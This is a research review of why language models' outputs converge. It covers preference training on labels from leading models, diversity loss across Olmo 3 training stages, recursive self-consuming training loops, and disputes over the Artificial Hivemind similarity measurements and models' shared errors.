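| Trained model | Single pairs | Nine generators, no judge | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
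| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

More generators helped three of the four models, but judged data was still better for all of them. The theory suggests that one reason is that only the middle tier's answers appeared as both chosen and rejected, so the habits that distinguished the top tier from the bottom one still helped predict which answer was chosen. The experiment is also an indirect test, because adding models changed the quality of the answers as well as the variety of styles.

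### Why delta learning worked elsewhere

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the official Tülu 3 data using answers from a single pair of small models. They repeated the test on an Olmo 2 model with 7 billion weights. Training on answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models raised its average score from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 it reached with Olmo 2's own judged data.

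The choice of benchmarks explains only part of the difference. The Tülu model's largest gain, from 12.2 to 36.1, came on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers and style may matter a lot. Without that benchmark, its average still rose by more than 4 points. The Tülu model's score on a test of competition math rose from 31.2 to 42.6, while OLMo2-1B's score on a similar test fell by about 1 point.

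The strength of the rejected answers may matter. OLMo2-1B's average rose by 0.46 and 0.67 points with the two pairs that used Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected model, and fell with the three pairs that used stronger rejected models. In two of those three, the rejected answers came from the finished version of OLMo2-1B, which scored 67% on grade-school math, while the model in training scored 52%. Training therefore steered the model away from answers better than its own, which Geng and colleagues suspected of causing harm in their two failed pairings. But Qwen2-1.5B gained most from one of those two Olmo pairs, so this can't be the whole explanation.

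Training settings could be another factor. Single-pair data often damaged models badly at a learning rate (the size of each training step) of one millionth, and the best results frequently came from a tenth of that rate. Smaller steps limit the damage from misleading clues but may also limit what a model can gain. The starting models also differed. Geng and colleagues used 7- and 8-billion-weight models that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, while most of the models in the later study were finished chat models, many of them smaller.

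Research on reasoning models supports delta learning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Nemotron model to prefer a 7B model's solutions over a 3B model's, without checking whether the solutions were right. The model did about as well as it did with verified solutions from DeepSeek-R1. As they replaced the 7B model with stronger ones, math scores changed little, but science and programming scores kept rising.

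Lee and colleagues also found that the correctness of the answers mattered surprisingly little to what the model learned. They built preference pairs from a single model's answers, covering every combination of right and wrong. Math scores rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They attribute much of the benefit of preference pairs to better reasoning, especially steps that follow logically from one another.

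A larger gap between generators can thus strengthen both the lesson in reasoning and the stylistic clues. Which matters more probably depends on the model being trained and the settings. No one has published a comparison that trains the same model on both groups' data with the same settings, so the disagreement remains open.

### Where variety disappears during training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of answers, which benchmark scores don't show, after each stage of training in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, from math and programming to summaries and stories. Their main measure converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averages the distances between these lists.

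Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows how each stage changed variety, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before preference training began. Its DPO data consisted entirely of pairs labeled by model size, and training on them removed only 4 points of variety. This small drop doesn't show that such labels are harmless, because less variety was left to remove. The Instruct version still had more variety when DPO began, and preference training accounted for about a third of its loss.

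Karouzos and colleagues link the early loss of variety to the training data. The Think model learned to imitate 2.3 million examples from two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model started from the result of that stage, and further fine-tuning on answers from more sources typically restored 40% of the lost variety. Leading models may therefore have reduced Olmo 3's variety mainly through the answers it learned to imitate, before preference labels could have any effect. However, the two versions differed in more than the number of sources, so the study can't establish how much each difference contributed.

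Another set of Olmo 3 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but were much less capable, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school math questions, compared with 93% for Think. Their training included no penalty for departing from a reference model, so under Sinha and colleagues' theory they should have been especially prone to collapse. Their training may have ended long before collapse set in.

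Some of the lost variety was variety in wrong answers, and losing that is an improvement. So Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On math, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on a test of following instructions, 83% did.

The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in creative writing. Sixteen stories from the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 completely distinct stories, while sixteen from the finished models had as much as 2.6. A model acting as judge still chose the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Readers who see one story each are probably better off, but anyone who asks for sixteen gets much the same story each time.

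None of this isolates the effect of standing, because Karouzos and colleagues measured only the combined effect of the size-labeled and judged halves of the Instruct version's DPO data. The sycophancy researchers trained Olmo 3 on each half separately, but they counted how often the models gave in to users. Measuring the variety of those models' answers would show whether the size-labeled half narrows a model more than the judged half does.

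## From one narrowed model to many similar ones

A model can lose variety without becoming more like any other model, as in the cooking example. Models become more alike only if training pushes them in the same direction, and strongly enough to outweigh their initial differences. Preference labels that favor the same leading model could have this effect, but so could several other things that developers share.

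### Two models with the same reward

In the solution of the training objective, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). For two answers, A and B, the result is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely A is than B:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

The last term is the same for every model trained with the same reward and β. Training therefore raises the log-odds of any two such models by the same amount, and the difference between them doesn't change.

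Suppose one model gives answer A 60% of the time and another gives it 20% of the time. Suppose also that A's reward is higher by 4β, which is about the gap that a 60/40 preference produces when β is 0.1. Training then multiplies each model's odds of giving A by exp(4), or about 55.

| | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of A before training | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
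| Chance of A after training | 98.8% | 93.2% | 5.6 points |
| Log-odds before training | 0.41 | −1.39 | 1.79 (ln 6) |
| Log-odds after training | 4.41 | 2.61 | 1.79 (ln 6) |

The models now look almost the same to a user. If each gives one answer, the answers differ 8% of the time, down from 56%. Someone who collected 16 answers from each model would get only A about a quarter of the time. In theory, though, the models still differ. The second gives B almost six times as often as the first, and if a developer trained both again with an equally strong reward for B, they would return to giving A 60% and 20% of the time.

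Models that talk to each other show a similar pattern without any training. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that their messages converge in meaning, although a classifier can still tell which model wrote each one.

The same reward can also make models less alike. If the second model had started at 0.1% instead of 20%, it would have reached only 5%, and the gap between the models would have grown from 60 points to 94. If the two models had followed different leaders, one favoring A and the other B, they would have ended at 98.8% and 0.5%, so both would have narrowed but they would almost never agree.

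The calculation assumes that training reaches its ideal solution and that both models learn exactly the same reward. In DPO, the models share only the preference pairs, so they could learn to prefer different responses to new prompts.

### Shared preferences, different values

Reward models do learn different things from the same data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They then compared the rankings of words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "family".

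Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and relationship words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values. Christian and colleagues had earlier noticed the contrast in two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The Gemma-based one gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". The original Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way before any preference training.

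To see how long the leanings last, the team trained its own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same settings and the same roughly 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two narrowed only during about the first third of training and never closed. In further runs on another dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs, more than twice as many as in HelpSteer3, the set of human comparisons that several developers share.

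Even training on 100,000 preference pairs did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. A large gap also remained between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences, though their training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too. The experiments mostly used one-word answers, and the team's own models had only 2 or 3 billion weights, so the results might differ for longer answers and larger models.

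These results weaken the case for convergence when each developer trains its own reward model. In the two-model example, suppose the second developer's reward model favored A by 2β instead of 4β. The second model would end at 65% instead of 93%, and the gap between the two models would be 34 points, not much smaller than the original 40.

Developers who share a finished reward model, and not just preference data, also share the leanings of its base model. Any other team that used Rufus-Air's reward model would get the same scores for the same answers. NVIDIA's two reward models started from a large Qwen3 model, and Christian and colleagues found that Qwen-based reward models favored relationship words even more than Gemma-based ones did. A leading model used as the base of a reward model could therefore pass its leanings on to rivals.

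### Repeating the process

The two-model case covers one round of training. In practice, a leading model writes the chosen answers, other developers train on them, the rankings change, and the best of the new models write the answers for the next round. A small preference could build up over many rounds.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the simplest version of this loop, with a single model. People see several of its outputs and pick one, and the next version of the model trains only on the picks. Something similar happens with Midjourney, which generates four images for each prompt. People enlarge their favorite, and researchers have collected the enlarged images into a training dataset.

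Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, and a model that starts by giving each equally often is trained in rounds on the outputs people choose. If people choose between two outputs at a time, A's share rises to 55% after one round and 89% after ten. If they choose among a very large number, it rises to 60% after one round and 98% after ten. Ferbach and colleagues proved that in this second case, t rounds have the same effect as preference training with β equal to 1/t, so ten rounds would do as much as one round of preference training with β at 0.1.

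Selection makes models alike only where people prefer some answers to others. In the long run, only the answers with the highest reward survive, but answers that tie for the highest keep their original proportions to one another. If people liked A and B equally, two models that started out giving A 60% and 20% of the time would stay at those rates.

That theory assumes unlimited data. With a limited sample, a rare answer can vanish by chance. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare variants even without selection against them. The first model in the example gives B 1.2% of the time after training. If its successor learned from 100 of its answers, there would be a 30% chance that none of them was B, and the difference that survives with unlimited data could then be lost.

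Preferences can also change as people get used to what models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added this to the loop by letting users' tastes drift toward the model's latest output. When the model trained only on selected output, whatever had a large enough initial advantage eventually took over, which the paper calls "winner lock-in". In one experiment, an image generator started out producing ten kinds of picture in about equal numbers. Airplanes made up more than 95% of the output after 20 rounds when simulated users initially preferred them, and cats took over when users initially preferred cats.

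A similar drift could happen among language models if developers kept retraining their judges on the current leader's answers. The judges would increasingly favor that leader's style. This is an analogy, since the experiment used one image model and did not rank competing models.

A leading model could keep influencing others after it is replaced. In the delta learning experiments, the trained model outscored the model that had written the chosen answers. If a model trained this way became the new leader, the next generation would be trained on its answers, which would carry any habits it had picked up from the old leader. Llama and then Qwen displaced earlier leaders, but we can't tell from that alone whether the habits being passed on changed too.

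### Fresh data and varied judges

Adding real data in every round can stop one choice from taking over. When Wei and colleagues filled 90% of each training batch with real images, split evenly among the ten kinds, the output stayed close to even whether users had started out preferring airplanes or cats. Their theorem guarantees a single outcome only if selected output is less than about 0.3% of the data, even with users who choose far less decisively than those in the experiment, so this limit is evidently very conservative.

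The choice of real data also matters. The same team wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. When the mix was half selected output and half real images divided evenly among categories, all four fell below 8%. Concentrating the real images on the categories that needed support kept all four above 8%, even when selected output made up 67% of the mix. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data protects less well when people deliberately choose badly.

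Variety among judges helps less if developers pool their choices. Suppose one group of judges picks A over B 60% of the time and an equally large group picks it 45% of the time. Together they pick A 52.5% of the time, so A still wins eventually, but more slowly than if the first group judged alone. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that a model trained only on raters' selections converges even when the raters differ and are inconsistent. If each group instead judged answers for its own model, one model would move toward A and the other toward B.

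Keeping the judges separate may not be enough when the models also learn from each other. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two such models in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. Enough real data again led to a single stable outcome. But selecting more of one model's training data to match its users' preferences could eventually make that model suit those users less well, because the effects passed through the other model and back.

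### Populations that learn from each other

A formula from Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, shows how much likeness to expect in a larger group. Each model has its own real data and also trains on other models' output. Let λ be the amount of model output relative to real data. If every model learns equally from the whole group, and each reproduces its training mix accurately, a model's average output settles at

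(its own real data + λ × the group's average output) / (1 + λ).

When λ is 1, half the data come from models. Each model ends up halfway between its own real data and the group average, so any two models differ half as much as their real data do. When 90% of the data come from models, they differ a tenth as much.

Now suppose instead that all the other models learn from one leader, which learns only from itself. If we replace the group's average with the leader's output, the distance between any two followers still falls to half at λ = 1 and a tenth at λ = 9. In this formula, a dominant leader changes where the models gather but not how close together they get.

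The formula also implies that if every model uses the same human text as its real data, their output won't differ. Sharing fresh human data can therefore keep each model from collapsing while making the models more alike. To preserve differences between models, developers need different human data.

In experiments with four image generators trained on different kinds of pictures, more model output and denser links between the generators generally made them more alike. These experiments did not use preference labels.

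In the closest test with language models, giving one model a larger share of the training text never made the others write more like it. For *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight small open models on a shared pool of their own texts for five generations. Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote between an eighth of the pool, an equal share, and 90% of it. All eight models drifted toward an odd style with far fewer common words such as "the" and "of". When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the other models ended up farther from its writing than they did with equal shares.

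Phi-2 mostly affected how fast the models drifted. When it wrote 90% of the pool, the group was about two and a half generations behind the group with equal shares. Phi-2 changed slowly in that case, so it kept supplying the others with text from an earlier stage of the drift. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half of the pool, the group did not slow down. The models lost common words because the researchers' text-generation settings discouraged repeated words. A shared way of generating data can therefore move models in the same direction even if none of them leads.

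The design may understate a leader's influence because each model restarted from its original weights in every generation, which kept influence from building up. Liu and Han contrast this with a 2025 study by Hung Anh Vu, Galen Reeves and Emily Wenger, in which models kept their weights for fifteen generations and did converge. In the newer study, the distance between the models fell by about four fifths when measured with one text-comparison program but changed little when measured with another. The experiment also had no chosen or rejected answers, so it didn't test the effect of a leader's preference pairs.

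Dividing data among more models can protect quality over time. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. In each of ten rounds, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it up again. A single model did best at first, but its predictions of real text soon got much worse. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average. Having several models still helped when Hodel and West replaced 10% of the model output with original text in each round. The study measured how well the models predicted human writing, so it doesn't show how fast the variety between models disappears.

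### Other reasons why models are alike

Open models share much more than preference labels. They are pretrained on similar text, and many have the same base model. When two companies adapt the same Qwen model, both versions start from identical weights, so their similarity may be weak evidence about the data each company added.

Developers also train models directly on other models' output, which is called distillation. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an especially thorough case, in which Mistral cut down a 24-billion-weight model to make three smaller ones, then trained them to match the original's probabilities for each next token. During fine-tuning, the smaller models learned from a stronger model, Mistral Medium 3. In later preference training, they generated their own candidate answers and a reward model ranked them. The smaller models would resemble their teachers even without the preference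 training.

Distillation can also pass the effects of preference training to a student model that isn't trained on preference pairs itself. Mistral found that students performed better when their teacher had already had preference training, even when the students were still in pretraining. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained to imitate a Qwen model before its own preference training, so any resemblance to Qwen could come from that imitation rather than from the size-labeled pairs.

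Companies have limited means of preventing distillation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that defenses against it worked much less well when the student model gave more weight to the most useful examples. Detecting distillation could help researchers trace similarities between models to their source. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that picks the most likely teacher from a list, but tests it only on image models.

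Shared benchmarks could also make models more alike by influencing which versions teams release. Suppose two teams each train ten versions of a model on unrelated data, without using a leading model's answers, and each releases the version that scores highest on the same test. If long, heavily formatted answers score better on that test, both teams will tend to release a model that writes them.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

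Researchers could isolate the effect of standing by keeping the models, prompts and answers the same and changing only the source of the labels. They could take six base models from different developers and fine-tune each on the same human-written answers. A leading model and a weaker one would then answer the same 100,000 prompts, and the researchers would train a copy of every base model on each of these versions of the data:

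| Version | Which answer is labeled "chosen" |
|---|---|
| Leader labels | Always the leader's |
| Blind labels | The one that people prefer without knowing who wrote it |
| Random labels | Either one, by coin flip |
| Different leaders | The leader's, but with a different leader for each base model |

The most important comparison is between the first two versions. Suppose the chance that two models' answers differ starts at 60%, then falls to 40% with leader labels and 45% with blind labels. The leading models' standing would account for 5 points of the 20-point fall, and the other 15 would come from preference training and the quality of the answers. Random labels would show how much of the fall comes from training on these texts alone.

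The last version tests whether sharing a leader matters. If models with different leaders become just as alike as models with the same leader, the cause is probably something all leaders have in common, or preference training itself. This comparison is less clean than the others because the answers change along with the labels.

Each base model appears in every version, so its pretraining text and original tendencies cannot explain a difference between versions. The researchers would also have to fix the training settings and the number of steps in advance, because picking the copy that scored best on the benchmark each time could itself make the models more alike.

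The effect might be small and hard to detect. If people agreed with the leader labels as often as GPT-4o agreed with the size rule in the delta learning experiments, only about 19,500 of the 100,000 labels would differ between the first two versions. Researchers could include more pairs on which the two sets of labels differ. They would also need several runs of each version, since two runs with the same data produce somewhat different models.

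They should also record the probability that each model assigns to a fixed set of acceptable answers, since samples can hide differences, as in the two-model case. These probabilities would show whether the differences had disappeared or were only hidden. To test the loop over generations, the researchers could then use the highest-ranked of the new models to write the chosen answers for another round.

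## How alike the models are, and compared with what

Nobody has run that experiment, but several teams have measured how alike existing models are. Different models often give similar answers to the same prompt and make the same mistakes. Researchers disagree about how alike independent models would be, so it is harder to say whether existing models are more alike than that.

### Measuring the likeness of open-ended answers

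It is easy to check whether two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice test, but stories and slogans are harder to compare because two answers can express the same idea in different words. Most researchers therefore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. Karouzos and colleagues did this for Olmo 3.

The usual way to compare two such lists, x and y, is their cosine similarity:

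cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (length of x × length of y).

Each list defines a direction in space, and the similarity of two lists is 1 when their directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. A similarity figure is useful only in comparison with those for other pairs of texts, and a figure of 0.8 doesn't mean that two texts share 80% of their content.

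Researchers also sort answers into groups, either by using a program to cluster embeddings that lie close together or by having a reader (often another language model) label the main idea of each answer. Labels are easier to check, because anyone can read the answer and see whether the label fits. But the measured variety depends on how finely the reader divides ideas. A reader who treats "time is an ocean" and "time is a river" as the same metaphor will find less variety than one who separates them.

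### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements in *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot and chose 100 for testing. They sampled 50 answers to each question from each of more than 70 open and closed models, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. Most of the published detail concerns 25 of the models.

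For each model and prompt, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity between every pair of the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, so most models repeated themselves a lot.

They also compared answers from different models and found that the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, although a different company built each model. Some answers shared wording. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth. That is not very surprising for models from one company, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also used several of the same phrases to advertise a range of iPhone cases.

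In another test, the team pooled all 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to a prompt and picked out the 50 most alike. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models.

Eight is hard to interpret without knowing how many models would appear if the answers were completely mixed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that number at 22 of the 25. If the answers contained no trace of which model wrote them, the 50 would be like a random draw from the pool, and each model would have about a 12.5% chance of being absent. By a simple count of models, the real result is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. But nobody knows how many of 25 human writers would appear in the same test.

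### How similar are two different ideas?

The similarity scores also need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores of answers to different prompts, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this baseline is far too low. A blurb for an invented religion will have little in common with a passage about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, and probably some vocabulary and a format, even when their ideas are unrelated.

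Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Jiang's team had shared with them the answers from 43 open models in the original study. To decide which answers expressed different ideas, they grouped answers to 50 prompts with a clustering program and had Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, label the ideas in 100 answers to each of 15 prompts.

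| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Almost none |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labeled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

Pairs of different ideas thus score almost as high as the least similar pairs of models in the original study. Two models with an average similarity of 0.71 might rarely share an idea, but that is less likely at an average of 0.82.

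The models are still somewhat more alike than expected under the stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 in one test, which is 1.9 times the share for different clusters and 3.1 times the share for different labeled ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

The ratio is only a rough guide, though. The 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is evidence that one model's answers vary little, but it doesn't show how often different models produce the same idea. The chart it comes from also appears to group prompts by average similarity, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues counted individual pairs.

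The stricter baseline could be too high because models wrote all the answers in it. If every model has picked up the same chatty style, that style could make different ideas look alike, and comparing against this baseline would hide a real form of convergence. Style seems to matter little when the topics differ, since two answers from one model to different prompts score only 0.11, but it might matter more when the topic is the same.

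Cosine similarity is also a fairly poor guide to whether two answers share an idea. About 73% of the time, a pair of answers labeled with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair labeled with different ideas, compared with 50% by chance.

Human answers to the same prompts would be the best comparison, but neither team has them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers for three prompts, but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. On other creative tasks, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found in 2025 that models' responses were much more alike than people's, according to a summary in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). That makes some real convergence more likely, but it doesn't show how large it is on everyday prompts.

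### Is time a river?

Jiang and colleagues illustrated their findings with the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They plotted answers from 25 models on a two-dimensional map, and most fell into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The map leaves out most of the differences between answers. It shows only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most, found with principal component analysis. For the 43 open models, those two directions account for only about 18% of the variation. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran clustering programs on the full embeddings, they found between 4 and 44 groups in their main tests, depending on the method.

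The answers read as though the models had few different ideas, although a large number of clusters might suggest otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to, for the original answers and 750 new ones from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Comparison | Original answers (43 models) | New answers (15 models) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
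| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The table leaves out many other images, including a sculptor, which appeared in 18.4% of the new answers but only 1.3% of the original ones. An answer that offers several metaphors can count more than once. Among the new answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and all of those came from 5 of the 15 models. Of the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river, and two of those 617 picked at random would have about a 73% chance of using the same image. The criticism of the "two clusters" is therefore correct, but it hardly makes the models look more varied, because one image dominates both sets of answers.

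Metaphors about time are unusually alike, however. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 11 other topics they had chosen in advance. In samples of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for 72% of metaphors about change and 68% of those about time, but only 24% of those about hope and 23% of those about nature. A test that used only one topic could make models look almost identical or quite varied, depending on the topic.

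People also compared time to a river long before language models existed. If 90% of human writers would do the same, models that write "river" 90% of the time match human habits. If only 30% would, the models have lost a lot of variety. Without human answers, we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

### Changing the prompt

The two teams also disagree about whether variety can be restored without retraining models. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing each next token that is supposed to increase variety, and the answers remained very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other remedies. They also doubt that min-p increases variety, because they reanalyzed human ratings collected by its inventors and found no advantage over ordinary sampling.

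They also tested an easier remedy, changing the prompt. They wrote five new versions of "Write a metaphor about…" and gave them to the 15 newer models for all 12 topics. In one version, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different.

All five versions made the pooled answers more varied on average. With the poet prompt, the average difference between two answers (1 minus their cosine similarity) rose from 0.34 to 0.44. These answers were about a quarter shorter than the originals, so extra length did not cause the increase. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to 34% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could assign to a recurring idea.

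The evidence for new ideas is weaker. On a measure that gives common ideas more weight, variety rose from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas with the original prompt to 4.0 with the poet prompt, but that difference could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5 failed to assign about 40% of the reworded answers to any recurring idea, up from 20%. The unassigned answers might contain many rare new ideas, or just unusual wording. The team didn't measure whether the new metaphors were good.

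Rewording the prompt did little to move the models apart. Even with the original prompt, the models were far from interchangeable. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.81, and the published figures imply about 0.65 for two answers from different models. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's answers and measured how far apart these averages were. Under four of the five new prompts, the averages were 3% to 12% closer together than under the original. Other measures showed the models differing in more ways than before, but not by larger amounts. A better prompt may therefore help someone who wants 50 ideas from one model more than someone who asks several models for independent opinions.

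The dispute is narrower than the critique suggests, because the current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues quote. They quote a conclusion that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", but the current text describes training as one part of a broader approach that includes sampling methods. It describes the river and weaver groups as visually prominent regions of a two-dimensional map. It also says that the comparison with answers to different prompts only gives a sense of scale and is not a matched baseline.

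### When models make the same mistakes

Tests with correct answers avoid some of these problems, but accurate models often agree just because they are both right. Two models that each get 95% of questions right must give the same answer at least 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

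The data came from two public leaderboards. HELM, run by Stanford, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. If two models both get such a question wrong and choose among the three wrong options at random, they will agree a third of the time. The other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. Most of these had ten options, so two models that were both wrong would agree at random only 12.7% of the time.

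The models agreed much more often than that, 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM were above the random baseline. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of their shared errors, which is unsurprising because one was based on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public explanation.

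On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with an estimated 7 or so percentage points more agreement between models, and having the same basic architecture with about 8 points more. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after accounting for these similarities. On HELM, the estimates imply 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

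This could mean that leading models are converging. It could also reflect which questions strong models still get wrong. Those questions may have an especially tempting wrong option, or the official answer may be wrong and good models agree on the right one.

Models that err independently can still agree often if some wrong options are more tempting than others. If models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two independent models that both miss it will choose the same option in 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of cases, compared with a third if the options were equally tempting. Tempting options also affect the result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper links many of these shared errors to options that look attractive.

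Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would predict. In the simplest version, two independent models that each get 80% of questions right will both be right on 64% of questions and both be wrong on 4%, so only agreement above 68% counts as excess. Their measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

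They also found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another and showed that shared mistakes are enough to produce this bias. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and none of the other 20. If both give the same wrong answer to 12 of those 20, the judge marks all 12 as correct and gives the weaker model a score of 72 instead of 60. An equally accurate model whose mistakes differed from the judge's would score lower.

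If a judge like this labeled preference pairs, it would mark some of its own mistakes as "chosen", and models trained on those labels could learn to repeat them.

### When hard questions explain the agreement

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is excess. They point out that an accuracy-based baseline treats all questions as equally difficult. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so the paper partly reexamines his own earlier work.

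Suppose two independent models each get 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 60%. From those scores alone, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions. Their actual agreement will be higher:

- On easy questions, 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.
- On hard questions, 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%.

The average is 70%. The two models appear to agree 18 points too often, although neither has influenced the other and their only similarity is that the same questions are hard for both.

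Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze human exams. It estimates the chance that model j gets item i right as

P(correct) = σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ measures how strongly the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so their estimates can also account for wrong options that many models choose. They then checked whether two models still tended to do better or worse than predicted on the same items.

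On both leaderboards, accounting for item difficulty removed much of the apparent similarity between models. Some pairs went from strongly positive correlations to slightly negative ones, meaning they agreed slightly less than the new baseline predicted. Most of the similarity remained in a version that treated every item as equally difficult.

Low excess agreement does not show that the models are nearly independent, because the baseline gets its difficulty estimates from the models themselves. If nearly all of them miss a question because they learned the same false claim, the method can classify the question as hard and no longer count the shared error as excess agreement.

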